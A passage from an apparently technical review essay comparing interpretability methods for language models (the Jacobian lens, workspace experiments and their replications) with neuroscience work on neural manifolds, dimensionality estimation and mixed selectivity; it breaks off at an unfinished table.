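The reverse case, in which a small part of the activity has a large effect, comes from Anthropic. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something like the "global workspace" of neuroscience. In that theory, the brain broadcasts a small selection of its information to many specialised processes, which makes the information available for speech and deliberate reasoning. (They take no position on whether language models have experiences.)

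Their tool, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction for each word in the vocabulary. They took 1,000 prompts and computed how a small change to the activation vector *h* at one position would change the final layer's vector at that position and at later ones. Averaging these sensitivities gives a single matrix *J* for each layer. Let *u* be the fixed vector that turns the final layer's activity into a score for the word "rugby". To a first approximation, ignoring a normalisation step, the contribution of *h* to that score is

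*u·*(*Jh*) = (*J*ᵀ*u*)*·h*

so *J*ᵀ*u* is the direction for "rugby" in the earlier layer. A small push along it makes the model, on average, more likely to write "rugby" now or later.

There are more words than dimensions, so these directions may span the whole space, in which case enough of them could rebuild any vector. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of vectors that a few of the directions, usually no more than 25, can form with positive weights.

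They also made a vector for each concept without using the lens. They recorded the model's activity just before it replied to "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split this vector into the best combination of 16 lens directions, called the J-space component, and a remainder. The J-space component accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance.

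To compare the two parts, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped its choice for another item in the category, using only one part of each item's concept vector. A swap succeeded if the new item entered the model's five most likely outputs. A separate experiment used questions with an unspoken intermediate step, such as working out that a web-spinning animal is a spider before giving its number of legs. There they used 25 lens directions, which covered about 10–15% of the variance, and a swap succeeded only if the new answer became the most likely output.

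| Part exchanged | Naming a choice | Unspoken step |
|---|---|---|
| Lens directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's lens coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

Some of the large gap between 59% and 5% arises because all the swaps in the naming experiment had the same size. A component with 6.5% of a vector's variance has about 25% of its length, and the remainder has about 97%, so making them equal enlarges the component nearly fourfold relative to the remainder. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much each part contributes to the concept vector's effect at its natural size, where the component's advantage would probably be smaller.

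The lens also selects directions for their tendency to make the model say a word, and the naming experiment measures whether the model says it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that some relationship is expected by construction. The zero in the last row is less impressive for the same reason. They held the lens coordinates fixed at every layer. In the last layers, the lens direction for "rugby" is close to the direction that produces the word, so fixing the coordinates there would block almost any route to saying it.

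The spider questions avoid most of these difficulties because the model never outputs the intermediate word. On these questions, the component still succeeds more often than the remainder, but the gap narrows to 61% against 28%. When the experimenters held the intermediate concept's lens coordinates fixed, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%, which is good evidence that the remainder had worked mainly through those coordinates.

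The network may still use the other 93% of the variance. The model still writes fluently and parses its input when the experimenters suppress its strongest lens directions. The lens can also miss directions the network uses, because it averages their effects over contexts. If a direction makes "rugby" more likely in half of all contexts and less likely by the same amount in the other half, its average effect is zero and the lens misses it, even though it affects the output every time. Ostrow (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, concludes from analysis and experiments on a toy transformer that the lens preferentially finds directions with coherent effects. The remainder may contain a great deal that the network uses in ways that depend on the context.

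### Attempts to repeat the workspace results

Outside groups have repeated some of this work on an open model, Qwen3.6-27B. Wang and Reid reimplemented eleven families of experiments. Swapping lens directions put the new item in the model's top five on 69% of trials. The model also used a swapped concept correctly across different questions on 42% of 192 trials, close to the 40% in Anthropic's study. Other results didn't replicate. Claude could usually name a concept that experimenters had injected into its activity, but no injected concept ranked higher than 173rd among Qwen's possible answers.

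Nanda's replication appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues), which Anthropic commissioned. He found a weak but positive effect on what Qwen reports. His attempts with poetry and arithmetic failed, which he thinks may be due to his own errors or a less capable model. He still considers the core claims replicated.

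His result for questions with an unspoken step is more of a problem. Swapping the intermediate concept seemed to work, but swapping the final answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy and relied on pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions are simply related. Swapping France for China might then change the answer by moving the activity towards Beijing, without the model looking up a capital. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues could argue against this explanation in Claude, because swapping the intermediate took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer. In Qwen, the results of the same edits are consistent with both explanations.

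Neither Nanda's list of experiments nor Wang and Reid's eleven families includes the split between component and remainder, and the 59% and 5% are still Anthropic's own figures for its own model. Wang and Reid found that 50 lens directions explain only 4.3% of the variance of Qwen's activations, so the small share isn't unique to Claude. When they removed the ten lens directions that best matched each activation vector, the model kept 64% of its correct answers, compared with 97% when they removed ten directions for random words. The effect is real but modest, and the experiment doesn't test the remainder.

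The missing experiment would take little compute, since Nanda reports that a lens made from ten prompts works almost as well as one made from a thousand.

### Readable in every task, used in some

The workspace study also contains a natural example of information that is readable but, for some purposes, unused. The model reads a Spanish passage that never mentions its language, and the word "Spanish" appears in the lens whatever the model has to do next. After the experimenters swapped the directions for Spanish and French, the model identified the passage's language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. Across eight passages, the swap changed the answers about language and author on nearly every trial, while leaving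 continuation and detection largely unaffected.

The model needs information about the language to continue in it, so it must get that information from elsewhere in its activity. In this case, we can't say whether the network uses the language without specifying the task and the representation.

The model can also use a line's length when the lens doesn't show it. When it continues a passage of fixed width, it breaks lines in roughly the right place, but no numbers appear in the lens, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties doesn't move the break. The earlier work on character counts found the curve that another Claude model uses for this task. When the experimenters asked how long a line was, numbers did appear in the lens, and the same replacement changed the answer from 46 to 65. A monitor that relied on the lens would therefore miss the count when the model uses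 it to break lines.

The lens probably misses directions that rarely or inconsistently affect the output across contexts. Wang and Reid think that, by design, it misses any content that isn't currently influencing the next word. This seems too strong, because the matrix *J* is an average over many contexts and stays the same on every input, and "Spanish" is visible in Claude even in tasks where the swap does nothing. In their own results on Qwen, however, the name of the language was readable only when the task made it relevant.

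### Brain-computer interfaces

Neuroscientists also have to distinguish what they can decode from what the brain uses. Bayones and colleagues describe how preparatory activity in motor areas can occupy different dimensions from activity during movement. An experimenter can therefore decode a planned reach while the arm stays still.

Nobody can yet set hundreds of neurons in a monkey's brain to a chosen pattern, so experimenters instead change what the neurons' activity does. In a brain-computer interface, a decoder turns the recorded activity into the motion of a cursor. The experimenter chooses the decoder and therefore knows which patterns affect the cursor. The open question is whether the animal can produce the patterns that a new decoder requires.

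Sadtler and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, measured the patterns that a population of motor cortex neurons normally produced, which lay mostly within about ten dimensions. They then changed how the decoder turned neural activity into cursor movement, so that monkeys could control the cursor either with existing patterns or only with new ones. Suppose two neurons always rise and fall together. If their sum used to move the cursor right and now moves it left, the monkey can adapt by using its existing patterns differently. If the difference between them now controls the cursor, the monkey has to make one neuron fire without the other, which it never normally does. The monkeys learned the first kind of mapping far more easily than the second, which they mostly failed to learn within a session.

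The dimensions predicted what the animals could learn, so they weren't just a convenient summary of the recordings. But this doesn't show which of the patterns the circuit can produce are used by other brain areas. The limit also isn't permanent, since Oby and colleagues reported in 2019 that monkeys could learn mappings outside these dimensions with several days of training, and that new activity patterns appeared as they did.

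In *Dynamical constraints on neural population activity* (2025), Oby and colleagues also tested the order of the patterns. They challenged monkeys to produce their natural sequences of activity in reverse, and the monkeys could not. The monkeys routinely produced each individual pattern, so the difficulty must lie in getting from one to the next. This supports the view that the circuit's connections produce the sequences. An experimenter who only decoded position from each pattern would have had no reason to expect the monkeys to fail.

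In a loosely parallel experiment from the workspace study, researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, and "orange" appeared in the lens. They report that similar instructions could not change the part of the model's representation outside the J-space. As with the monkeys, some dimensions seem to be under flexible control and others not. The comparison would be closer if researchers rewarded a model for activity along directions they had chosen in advance, some inside its usual patterns and some outside, and measured how quickly it learned each.

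### What a convincing test of use would include

A researcher might claim that a direction in the middle of a language model encodes whether the subject is plural, and that certain later attention heads use it to choose the verb form. To support this claim, the researcher should find the direction using one set of sentences, then test it unchanged on sentences with a different structure. The same procedure should fail on an untrained copy of the model.

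Researchers can get useful evidence without editing the network's activations. In "the key to the cabinets", a probe may wrongly classify the subject as plural. If the model uses the direction the probe found, it should be more likely to write "are" on the sentences where the probe makes this mistake, even among sentences of similar difficulty. Because the activations are unedited, they stay within the range the network normally produces, but something else could cause both errors.

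The edits should swap values between real sentences without rescaling them. For comparison, the researcher should make changes of the same size along random directions and along other directions from which a probe can decode grammatical number equally well. The size of the effect matters more than whether it is above zero, because a large enough change in almost any direction will have some effect.

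The researcher must also test the route by which the edit affects the verb. If the researcher makes the edit but holds the input to the named heads at its original value, the effect on the verb should disappear. If only those heads receive the edited value, most of the effect should remain. On ordinary sentences, the activity that carries the effect should also vary with whether the subject is singular or plural. In the three-neuron network, the patch along (1, 1, 0) fails this last requirement because its effect travels through a neuron that is always zero on ordinary inputs.

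If the edits have no effect, the researcher should edit more directions and layers before concluding that the model doesn't use the information, since Ouro's later passes could restore what a narrow edit removed. If the wider edits still change the verb no more than random ones do, while the probe remains accurate, the direction is readable but unused for that task. If the edits do have an effect, and it persists when the named heads can't receive them, the model may well use the information, but the researcher's account of how is wrong.

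## How many dimensions does a representation have?

Sadtler and colleagues found that a monkey's motor cortex activity lay mostly within about ten dimensions. They counted straight axes, which gives the linear dimension. If that activity forms a curved shape, its intrinsic dimension, the number of variables needed to locate a point on it, would be smaller. Both numbers can also change with the number of neurons and trials recorded.

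*Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (Jazayeri and Ostojic, 2021) proposes that the intrinsic dimension reflects what a population encodes, while the linear dimension, which the paper calls embedding dimension, reflects how the circuit processes it.

### Counting axes

Researchers usually count axes with principal component analysis (PCA). It finds the direction along which the activity varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. The variances along these axes are the eigenvalues *λᵢ* of the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of neurons varies together. Noise makes nearly every eigenvalue larger than zero, so researchers need a rule for how much weight to give each one.

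One common rule is the participation ratio:

PR = (Σ *λᵢ*)² / Σ *λᵢ*²

If the variance is spread equally over *m* axes, the ratio is *m*. For eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 1, it is

(4 + 1 + 1)² / (16 + 1 + 1) = 36/18 = 2

The activity extends along three axes, but the first accounts for two thirds of the variance, so the ratio is lower than three. Another rule counts how many axes are needed to reach a chosen share of the variance. Here the first two axes account for 83%, so the answer is two at an 80% threshold and three at a 90% threshold. Both thresholds are common.

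The rules disagree far more when the eigenvalues have a long tail. Suppose there are 10,000 axes and the variance of the *n*th is proportional to 1/*n*. The participation ratio is about 58, but reaching 80% of the variance takes about 1,400 axes, and reaching 90% takes about 3,800. The eigenvalues also have no gap that would mark a natural place to stop.

PCA also returns axes whether or not the data form any particular shape. Bayones and colleagues therefore use "manifold" only for a reproducible shape inferred from the activity, and call the output of a method like PCA a subspace.

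### One angle, many axes

The circle traced by the four cosine-tuned neurons has an intrinsic dimension of one and a linear dimension of two, and more neurons of the same kind would not change either number. A neuron with preferred direction *a* responds with

cos(*θ* − *a*) = cos *a* cos *θ* + sin *a* sin *θ*

which is a weighted sum of the same two quantities, cos *θ* and sin *θ*, whatever *a* is.

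Narrower tuning does change the linear dimension. De and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*, worked out the eigenvalues for a large population of neurons with bell-shaped tuning to a circular variable. If a full turn has length 1 and each neuron's tuning has width *σ*, the eigenvalues are proportional to

exp(−4π²*σ*²*p*²), for *p* = 0, ±1, ±2, …

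Each *p* stands for a wave that completes *p* cycles around the ring. A narrow bump contains many fast waves, and each wave adds its own axes. About 0.44/*σ* axes hold 95% of the variance, which is about nine axes for a tuning width of 18 degrees (*σ* = 0.05) and about 44 for 3.6 degrees. (These figures include one axis for the neurons' average activity, which PCA usually subtracts.) The heading alone still locates every point, so the intrinsic dimension stays at one.

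Jazayeri and Ostojic describe a study by Chaudhuri and colleagues of head-direction cells in mice. The activity formed a ring, which is one-dimensional, but the ring was bent like a twisted elastic band and so spanned many axes. *Encoding of interdependent features of head direction and angular head velocity* reports that, in a network model of head direction, the effective dimension of equal-sized groups of units rose steadily as their tuning narrowed.

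When a population encodes several variables, its linear dimension can be far larger than the number of variables. De and Chaudhuri proved that the linear dimension grows exponentially with the number of variables for two common families of tuning curves. For example, a population with broad bell-shaped tuning to eight variables needs more than 600,000 axes to hold 95% of its variance. More data would not lower this figure, because the result already assumes noiseless responses and as many neurons as necessary. De and Chaudhuri add that the gap may be modest for cells with broad tuning to one or two variables, such as head-direction cells.

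### Estimating the number of variables from distances

To estimate intrinsic dimension without assuming that the activity lies in a flat subspace, researchers often compare the distances between neighbouring points. The two-nearest-neighbour estimator, which Facco and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses the ratio *μ* = *r*₂/*r*₁, where *r*₁ is the distance from a point to its nearest neighbour and *r*₂ is the distance to its second nearest.

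Suppose the points near a given point spread evenly through a flat region of dimension *D*. The volume within a distance *r* grows as *rᴰ*. Once we know *r*₂, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere closer than that, so the probability that it lies within *r*₂/*t* is *t*⁻ᴰ. This gives

P(*μ* > *t*) = *t*⁻ᴰ

On a line, a point's second-nearest neighbour is more than twice as far away as its nearest in half of all cases. On a plane, this happens in a quarter of cases, and in ten dimensions it happens in about one in a thousand.

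Researchers can then read *D* from the observed ratios. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) describes the usual procedure. The ratios are sorted, *F* is the fraction of them up to a given value of *μ*, and the slope of −log(1 − *F*) plotted against log *μ* is the estimate. Maximum likelihood gives a simpler formula for *n* points:

*D* ≈ *n* / Σ log *μᵢ*

Related estimators use more distant neighbours. GRIDE, for example, can compare a point's distance to its 64th neighbour with its distance to its 128th. These estimators all assume that the density of points is roughly constant across the neighbourhood, which is less likely to hold when the neighbourhood is larger.

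### How the estimates go wrong

In *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues (2026) tested several methods for estimating intrinsic dimension on a small recurrent network that had to respond in the direction of a stimulus. The network's activity formed a bent cone. Distance along the cone represented the time since the trial began, and the angle around it represented the response, so they expected an intrinsic dimension of about two.

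| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Parallel analysis, which counts axes with more variance than shuffled data would give | 7 |
| Two nearest neighbours | 7.03 |
| Two nearest neighbours, after removing many of the points | 2.05 |
| Maximum likelihood with more neighbours | 3.34 |
| Fadanni and colleagues' own method | 2.35 |

The first two methods gave seven for different reasons. Parallel analysis counted the extra axes into which the cone bends. Noise inflated the nearest-neighbour estimate, because it spreads points in every direction and matters most when neighbours are very close together. Removing points left the remaining neighbours further apart than the noise could move them. A researcher who didn't know the answer might have taken the two methods' agreement as confirmation.

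Curvature can also raise an estimate. Fadanni and colleagues built their method on the full correlation integral, which fits a formula to the distances between all pairs of points. It works with few samples but assumes that the points form a flat cloud that looks the same in every direction. It gave an estimate of 2.73 for a rolled-up two-dimensional sheet. They got 2.04 when they applied it to small neighbourhoods and discarded those that looked curved or fitted badly.

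Too few samples usually make nearest-neighbour estimates too low. Sampling a region at ten points per side takes 100 points in two dimensions but ten billion in ten. With fewer points, the neighbours are too far away for the assumption of even density to hold. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) shows that the shortfall grows drastically as the true dimension rises. Noise has the opposite effect and raises estimates, so researchers can't safely treat an estimate as either an upper or a lower limit.

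A few huge activations, like those of the outlier coordinates in a transformer's residual stream, can distort the count of axes as well. Suppose 1,000 coordinates vary independently with variance 1, so the participation ratio is 1,000. If one of them starts to vary twenty times as widely, its variance becomes 400 and the ratio falls to

(999 + 400)² / (999 + 400²) ≈ 12

The other 999 coordinates haven't changed. Rescaling every coordinate to the same variance would restore the ratio to 1,000, but it would also amplify coordinates that are mostly noise. Whether to rescale depends on the purpose, so researchers should report whether they did.

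### What limits the dimension of cortical activity

Low-dimensional activity in an experiment may only mean that the task was simple. Gao, Ganguli and colleagues made this precise in *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement* (2017). They considered activity averaged over repeated trials, and asked how far each task variable has to change before the activity becomes substantially different. Up to a constant, the dimension cannot exceed the product, over all the variables, of

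range of the variable / distance over which activity stays similar

Suppose a reach lasts 600 milliseconds and activity stays similar for about 100 milliseconds. Dividing the two gives a factor of six. If reaches can go in any direction and activity stays similar over about 90 degrees, the second factor is four. The activity would then have at most about 24 dimensions, even if the experimenter recorded a million neurons. If the measured dimension is close to this limit, recording more neurons won't reveal more dimensions, but a richer task might. A dimension far below the limit would be better evidence that the circuit itself restricts the activity.

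Natural images are a much richer set of inputs. In *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019) showed mice 2,800 natural images, twice each, while recording about 10,000 neurons in the primary visual cortex. They used the repeats to separate responses to the images from noise. The variance of the *n*th component fell roughly as 1/*n*, the kind of spectrum for which different counting rules give very different answers.

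They connected the rate of decline to smoothness, meaning that a small change in the image should produce only a small change in the response. The waves on a ring show how the argument works. A wave with *p* cycles changes *p* times as fast as a wave with one, so it contributes *p*²*λₚ* to the average squared rate of change. With *λₚ* proportional to *p*⁻ᵅ, the total stays finite only if *α* is greater than 3. For stimuli with *d* dimensions the condition becomes

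*α* > 1 + 2/*d*

This limit is close to 1 when *d* is large, so an exponent just above 1 means the responses to natural images have about as many dimensions as a smooth code allows. The theory also predicts a steeper decline for simpler sets of stimuli, which Stringer and colleagues found.

Reanalyses support the high dimension more clearly than the exact power law. Fadanni and colleagues applied their method to one of the mice and also found a high-dimensional manifold, which matters because the original analysis used only linear methods. In *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex*, Pospisil and Pillow (2025) found that two slopes fit the spectrum better than one, and that the later components fall faster than Stringer and colleagues had reported. This would put more of the variance in the early components.

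### Does the dimension keep growing with more neurons?

Manley and colleagues (2024) recorded up to a million neurons across the mouse cortex and reported that dimensionality grew with the number of neurons recorded, without levelling off. The task-complexity limit concerns averaged responses in a controlled task, so this result doesn't contradict it. But the growth is hard to interpret, because an estimate of dimensionality can increase with the number of neurons recorded even when the population's dimensionality is fixed.

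Amin (2026), in *Structure is in the zoom*, gives a formula for this effect. If the true participation ratio is *d* and a researcher has *n* independent samples from a bell-shaped distribution, the measured ratio will be about

*d*(*n* − 1) / (*d* + *n*)

For a population with *d* = 100, 50 samples give a measured dimension of about 33, 100 samples give 50, and 1,000 samples give 91. Researchers often summarise such growth by an exponent *θ*, where doubling the data multiplies the measured dimension by 2ᶿ. For this same population, the exponent is about 0.6 between 50 and 100 samples but only 0.07 between 1,000 and 2,000.

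Amin found a similar problem in a recording of 11,311 neurons from mouse visual cortex. The exponent was 0.25 when he added stimulus presentations at random, 0.30 when he added one direction of a moving pattern at a time, and 0.35 when he added neighbouring neurons. He then compared each exponent with the one from random subsets of the same sizes.

| What was added | Exponent | From random subsets | Difference |
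|---|---|---|---|
| Random presentations | 0.253 | 0.233 | 0.020 |
| Stimulus directions | 0.305 | 0.065 | 0.240 |
| Neighbouring neurons | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.004 |

Only the stimulus directions added much beyond sampling. Trial-to-trial variation differed between directions, so each new direction added variation along axes where the others had little. Across 18 recordings, the exponents from random presentations ranged from 0.11 to 0.75 but stayed close to what sampling alone would produce.

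The result for neighbouring neurons is relevant to Manley and colleagues' work because they also added neurons in this way, but Amin didn't reanalyse their data. The result means that one laboratory's exponent can't be compared with another's, or with an artificial network's, unless both use the same subset sizes and add data in the same way. It doesn't show that larger recordings contain no new dimensions.

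### The middle layers of language models

In many language models, the estimated intrinsic dimension rises through the early layers, peaks near the middle and then falls. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2025) linked the peak to the layers where models build abstract features of language.

In *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026) asked whether the same layers best predict activity in the human brain. They used brain scans from three people who listened to about 20 hours of stories, and electrode recordings from nine people who heard a 30-minute podcast. For each layer, they fitted a linear map from the model's activations to the brain data. They estimated each layer's dimension separately, from 10,000 short passages of ordinary text.

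In six language models, layers with a higher estimated dimension predicted brain activity better, with a rank correlation of 0.88 for brain scans and 0.83 for electrode recordings. In three speech models, the correlations were only 0.40 and 0.29. In the language models, how well a layer predicted the next word was less closely related to how well it predicted brain activity. The layers that best predicted brain activity were 40–70% of the way through the model, while next-word prediction kept improving until the last layer.

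These correlations are weaker evidence than their size suggests. Adjacent layers resemble one another, so they are not independent observations. Any quantity that peaks in the middle of a model would also correlate with brain prediction. Cheng and colleagues also finetuned models to predict the brain and found that this raised both the estimated dimension and the semantic content of the activations. This strengthens the link between dimension and brain prediction, but doesn't show that raising the dimension improves prediction.

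One can change a layer's dimension without changing what a linear map can extract from it. Stretching the weaker axes until all have equal variance raises the participation ratio to its maximum, but an ordinary linear regression can undo the stretching exactly. Cheng and colleagues treat dimension as a sign of abstraction rather than the cause of the brain's similarity to the model, which seems the more defensible claim.

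### Words, neighbours and false comparisons

The choice of text can change which of two kinds of words has the higher estimated dimension. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, compared activations for passages ending in a noun with those for passages ending in a preposition. Nouns had the higher estimate in nearly every layer of Qwen3-8B. But when they used 25 words of each kind, with 400 passages per word, prepositions had the higher estimate.

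The reason is that activations for the same word tend to cluster together. Suppose a dataset has *N* passages with *n* different final words, each used equally often, and the estimator looks as far as the *k*th neighbour. Each word has *N*/*n* passages. If *k* is smaller than this, the estimator can stay within one word's cluster and measure how the word varies with context. Otherwise it must reach other words, and it begins to measure how the words are arranged. The change starts at

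*n* = *N*/*k*

With 10,000 passages and *k* = 128, the predicted point is about 78 words. The original comparison had more than 2,600 nouns but only about 43 prepositions, so it largely compared the arrangement of many nouns with the variation of individual prepositions across contexts. Osman and colleagues found the change at the predicted point in eight models. The peak in the middle layers appeared both above and below that point, which is good evidence that it isn't an artefact of this kind. They also found a second, sharper peak in late layers, but only around the change, and attribute it to the estimator.

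Schulte and Rügamer have a more basic objection. Nearly all the operations in a neural network are Lipschitz, meaning they stretch distances by at most a fixed factor. Such operations can't increase the intrinsic dimension, in the strict mathematical sense, from one layer to the next. The estimates do rise, so they can't be measuring the true dimension, even with a constant bias.

The proof is sound, but the strict definition is not much use here. It describes what happens at infinitely small distances, and Schulte and Rügamer point out that it gives a dimension of exactly zero for every layer of a language model, because a finite vocabulary produces only separate points. Researchers can measure the dimension only at the distances between their samples. A hundred points scattered over a strip one metre long and one millimetre wide are typically about a centimetre apart, so the strip looks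 like a line. If a layer stretches the width to a metre, the same points look two-dimensional, although the strip already had two dimensions.

Schulte and Rügamer's measurements suggest that something like this happens in language models. In early layers, the distances to near and distant neighbours grow by similar amounts, which brings their ratios closer to one. For example, if the distances *r*₁ and *r*₂ go from 1 and 1.2 to 3 and 3.2, the estimate from that ratio rises from about 5 to about 15. Across layers, the estimates closely followed the entropy of the eigenvalues, which measures how evenly the variance is spread over straight axes. The peak may therefore be a real change in the spread of variance that researchers have mistaken for a change in the number of variables. This is hard to reconcile with Cheng and colleagues' finding that linear measures of dimension gave weaker results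 than the nearest-neighbour one, and nobody has yet done so.

### Why no dimension counts the features

The linear dimension can't exceed the number of neurons, so it can't equal the number of features when a layer stores more features than it has neurons, as in superposition. The intrinsic dimension doesn't give the number of stored features either. Suppose a layer with 100 neurons stores 1,000 features, and five of them are active on each input with independently varying strengths. Inputs with the same five active features fill a five-dimensional region, so the intrinsic dimension is five. The linear dimension is 100. Both would stay the same if the layer stored 10,000 features, with five still active on each input.

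In practice the estimator probably wouldn't find the five dimensions. There are about eight trillion ways to choose five features from 1,000, so almost no two inputs in a real dataset would activate the same set. An input's nearest neighbours would come from different regions, and the estimate would mix the variation within a region with the arrangement of the regions, as it did with Osman and colleagues' nouns.

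The linear dimension can also be much larger than the number of variables, as it is for a ring with narrow tuning. So the linear dimension alone isn't evidence for or against superposition.

### Which uses are justified

Linear dimension is a sensible measure for practical questions about straight axes, such as how far a researcher can compress a recording before a linear decoder loses accuracy. The researcher can test this directly by removing axes and measuring how much accuracy drops. A variance threshold alone is a poor substitute for this test, because an axis with little variance can still have a large effect on the network's output.

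Intrinsic dimension is most useful when the expected dimension is small and the researcher has some idea of what the variables are. The estimate should stay about the same over a range of neighbourhood sizes, and the researcher should be able to name coordinates that locate the points, like time and response angle on the cone. Without such coordinates, the researcher learns little about the code from an estimate of 2.3.

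Researchers can use either measure to compare layers or networks if the inputs, sample sizes, neighbourhood sizes and treatment of outliers are the same. Comparisons between brains and artificial networks rarely meet these conditions, because brain recordings are noisier and include only some of the neurons. Researchers could add similar noise to the network's activations and sample as many units as there are recorded neurons, then check whether the difference in dimensionality remains.

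A stronger check would be to add structure of known dimension to real data. Researchers could add either a ring with a chosen tuning width or two unrelated variables to a layer's recorded activations, at a realistic strength, and test whether an estimator detects the change at their actual sample size. If it gave the same estimate after adding one variable as after adding two, they could not rely on it to tell whether two layers differ by one variable.

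## What is gained when neurons mix variables?

A population's linear dimension can be much larger than the number of variables it encodes, partly because some neurons respond to combinations of variables. Such a neuron might fire for a red light only when the animal is hungry. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity, and it is very common in the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning and working memory.

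Researchers disagree about what mixed variables in neurons mean. Mixing may be a useful code that lets later neurons compute things they otherwise couldn't. It may instead be a by-product of learning or of untidy wiring, and persist because it does no harm. Or the neurons may be orderly and only appear to mix variables because the researcher has described them with the wrong ones.

Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) argue that mixing variables serves a function. When monkeys learn a demanding task, about 40% of randomly sampled prefrontal neurons become involved in it. If each neuron could take part in only one task, monkeys would run out of neurons after two or three tasks. This is a good argument that tasks share neurons, but a shared neuron could still respond to only one variable within each task. The argument for mixing within a task depends on what later neurons can do with the mixed responses.

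### Same or different

Suppose one neuron carries a variable *a* and another carries *b*, and each variable is either +1 or −1. A later neuron should fire only when *a* and *b* agree, which is the exclusive-or problem with the two answers swapped. No weighted sum of *a* and *b* with a threshold can do this, because the sums for the two cases where the neuron should fire add up to the same total as the sums for the two where it shouldn't. The same was true of black circles and white triangles in the sparse code for coloured shapes.

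A third neuron could carry the product *ab*, which is +1 when the variables agree and −1 when they differ. The later neuron could then tell from this input alone whether they agree. It could also produce all 16 possible patterns of answers, because *c*₀ + *c*₁*a* + *c*₂*b* + *c*₃*ab* has four adjustable numbers and only four cases to fit. Without the product, it can produce only 14. The loss grows quickly with the number of variables. Without mixing, a weighted sum can produce only 104 of 256 patterns for three variables and 1,882 of 65,536 for four.

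A neuron that computes ReLU(*a* + *b*) would work in place of the product, since 2ReLU(*a* + *b*) − *a* − *b* is 2 when the variables agree and 0 when they differ. But only nonlinear mixing increases what a linear readout can compute. A neuron that carries the plain sum *a* + *b* adds nothing, because the later neuron could already form that sum.

The product neuron also shows that whether a neuron mixes variables can depend on which variables the observer chooses. Its average response is the same for both values of *a* and for both values of *b*, so it would appear selective for neither in a standard test. But if the animal's task is to judge whether two pictures match, the same neuron encodes only whether they match. We could also take *a* and *c* = *ab* as the basic variables, in which case *b* = *ac* and the neuron for *b* mixes them.

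### Prefrontal neurons on error trials

Rigotti and colleagues (2013) looked for this advantage in 237 prefrontal neurons from two monkeys. The monkeys saw two objects in succession and had to remember the objects and their order. They then had to recognise the sequence in some blocks of trials and reproduce it in others, by looking at the objects in turn. Four possible objects make 12 ordered pairs, so the two tasks gave 24 conditions.

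The researchers added noise that made each neuron's average response the same in both tasks. A decoder that read the whole population could still identify which task the monkey was doing, because the neurons still responded differently to particular combinations of task and object.

They then estimated how many on/off labellings of the 24 conditions a linear readout could produce, out of a possible 2²⁴ (about 17 million). They defined dimension as the base-2 logarithm of the number it could produce. This measures what a readout can do, whereas the participation ratio measures how the variance is spread. With enough neurons, the dimension reached its maximum of 24, but it stayed below 8 for simulated neurons that each encoded one aspect of the task. The figure of 24 is partly an extrapolation, because reaching it took more than the 237 recorded neurons and the researchers made the extra ones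 by relabelling the objects in the recorded responses.

On correct trials of the reproduction task, the dimension was close to its maximum of 12. It dropped significantly when the monkeys made mistakes, although a decoder could still identify both objects just as well. The drop disappeared when the researchers removed the nonlinear part of each neuron's response, but not when they removed the linear part. So the neurons mixed the objects less reliably on error trials.

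*A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports a similar result in mice. The rewarded direction depended on an exclusive-or of two cues, and cells in the retrosplenial cortex carried 86% less information about this combination on error trials than on correct ones. The mice took about as long on both kinds of trial, so they probably hadn't just stopped paying attention.

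These results make it less likely that mixing is a by-product with no function, but they are still correlations. Rigotti and colleagues point out that nonlinear mixing is more easily disturbed by activity unrelated to the task. Such activity could weaken the mixing and separately cause a mistake.

### Transfer to untried conditions

If a code that can support every possible rule treats each condition as unrelated to the rest, what an animal learns in one condition won't help it in another. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) therefore used two measures in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*.

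To measure the first, which Bernardi and colleagues call shattering dimensionality, researchers divide the conditions into two equal groups in every possible way, train a linear decoder on each split, and average the decoders' accuracy. To measure the second, cross-condition generalisation, they train a decoder for *a* using only cases where *b* = +1, then test it where *b* = −1. Bernardi and colleagues call a variable abstract if the decoder does better on the new cases than it would if the conditions lay at random positions.

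The two measures trade off against each other, but a representation can score well on both. Suppose the third neuron carries *δab*, where *δ* is the strength of the mixing. When *b* = +1, the activity vectors for the two values of *a* are (1, 1, *δ*) and (−1, 1, −*δ*). A simple decoder trained on these cases reads along their difference, (1, 0, *δ*), and outputs 1 + *δ*² for *a* = +1. When *b* = −1, the vector for *a* = +1 is (1, −1, −*δ*) and the decoder outputs 1 − *δ*², which has the correct sign if |*δ*| < 1. The parallelism score is the cosine of the angle between the directions in which activity changes with *a* in the two cases.

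| Mixing *δ* | Signal for "same or different" | Decoder for *a*, trained cases | Decoder for *a*, new cases | Parallelism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
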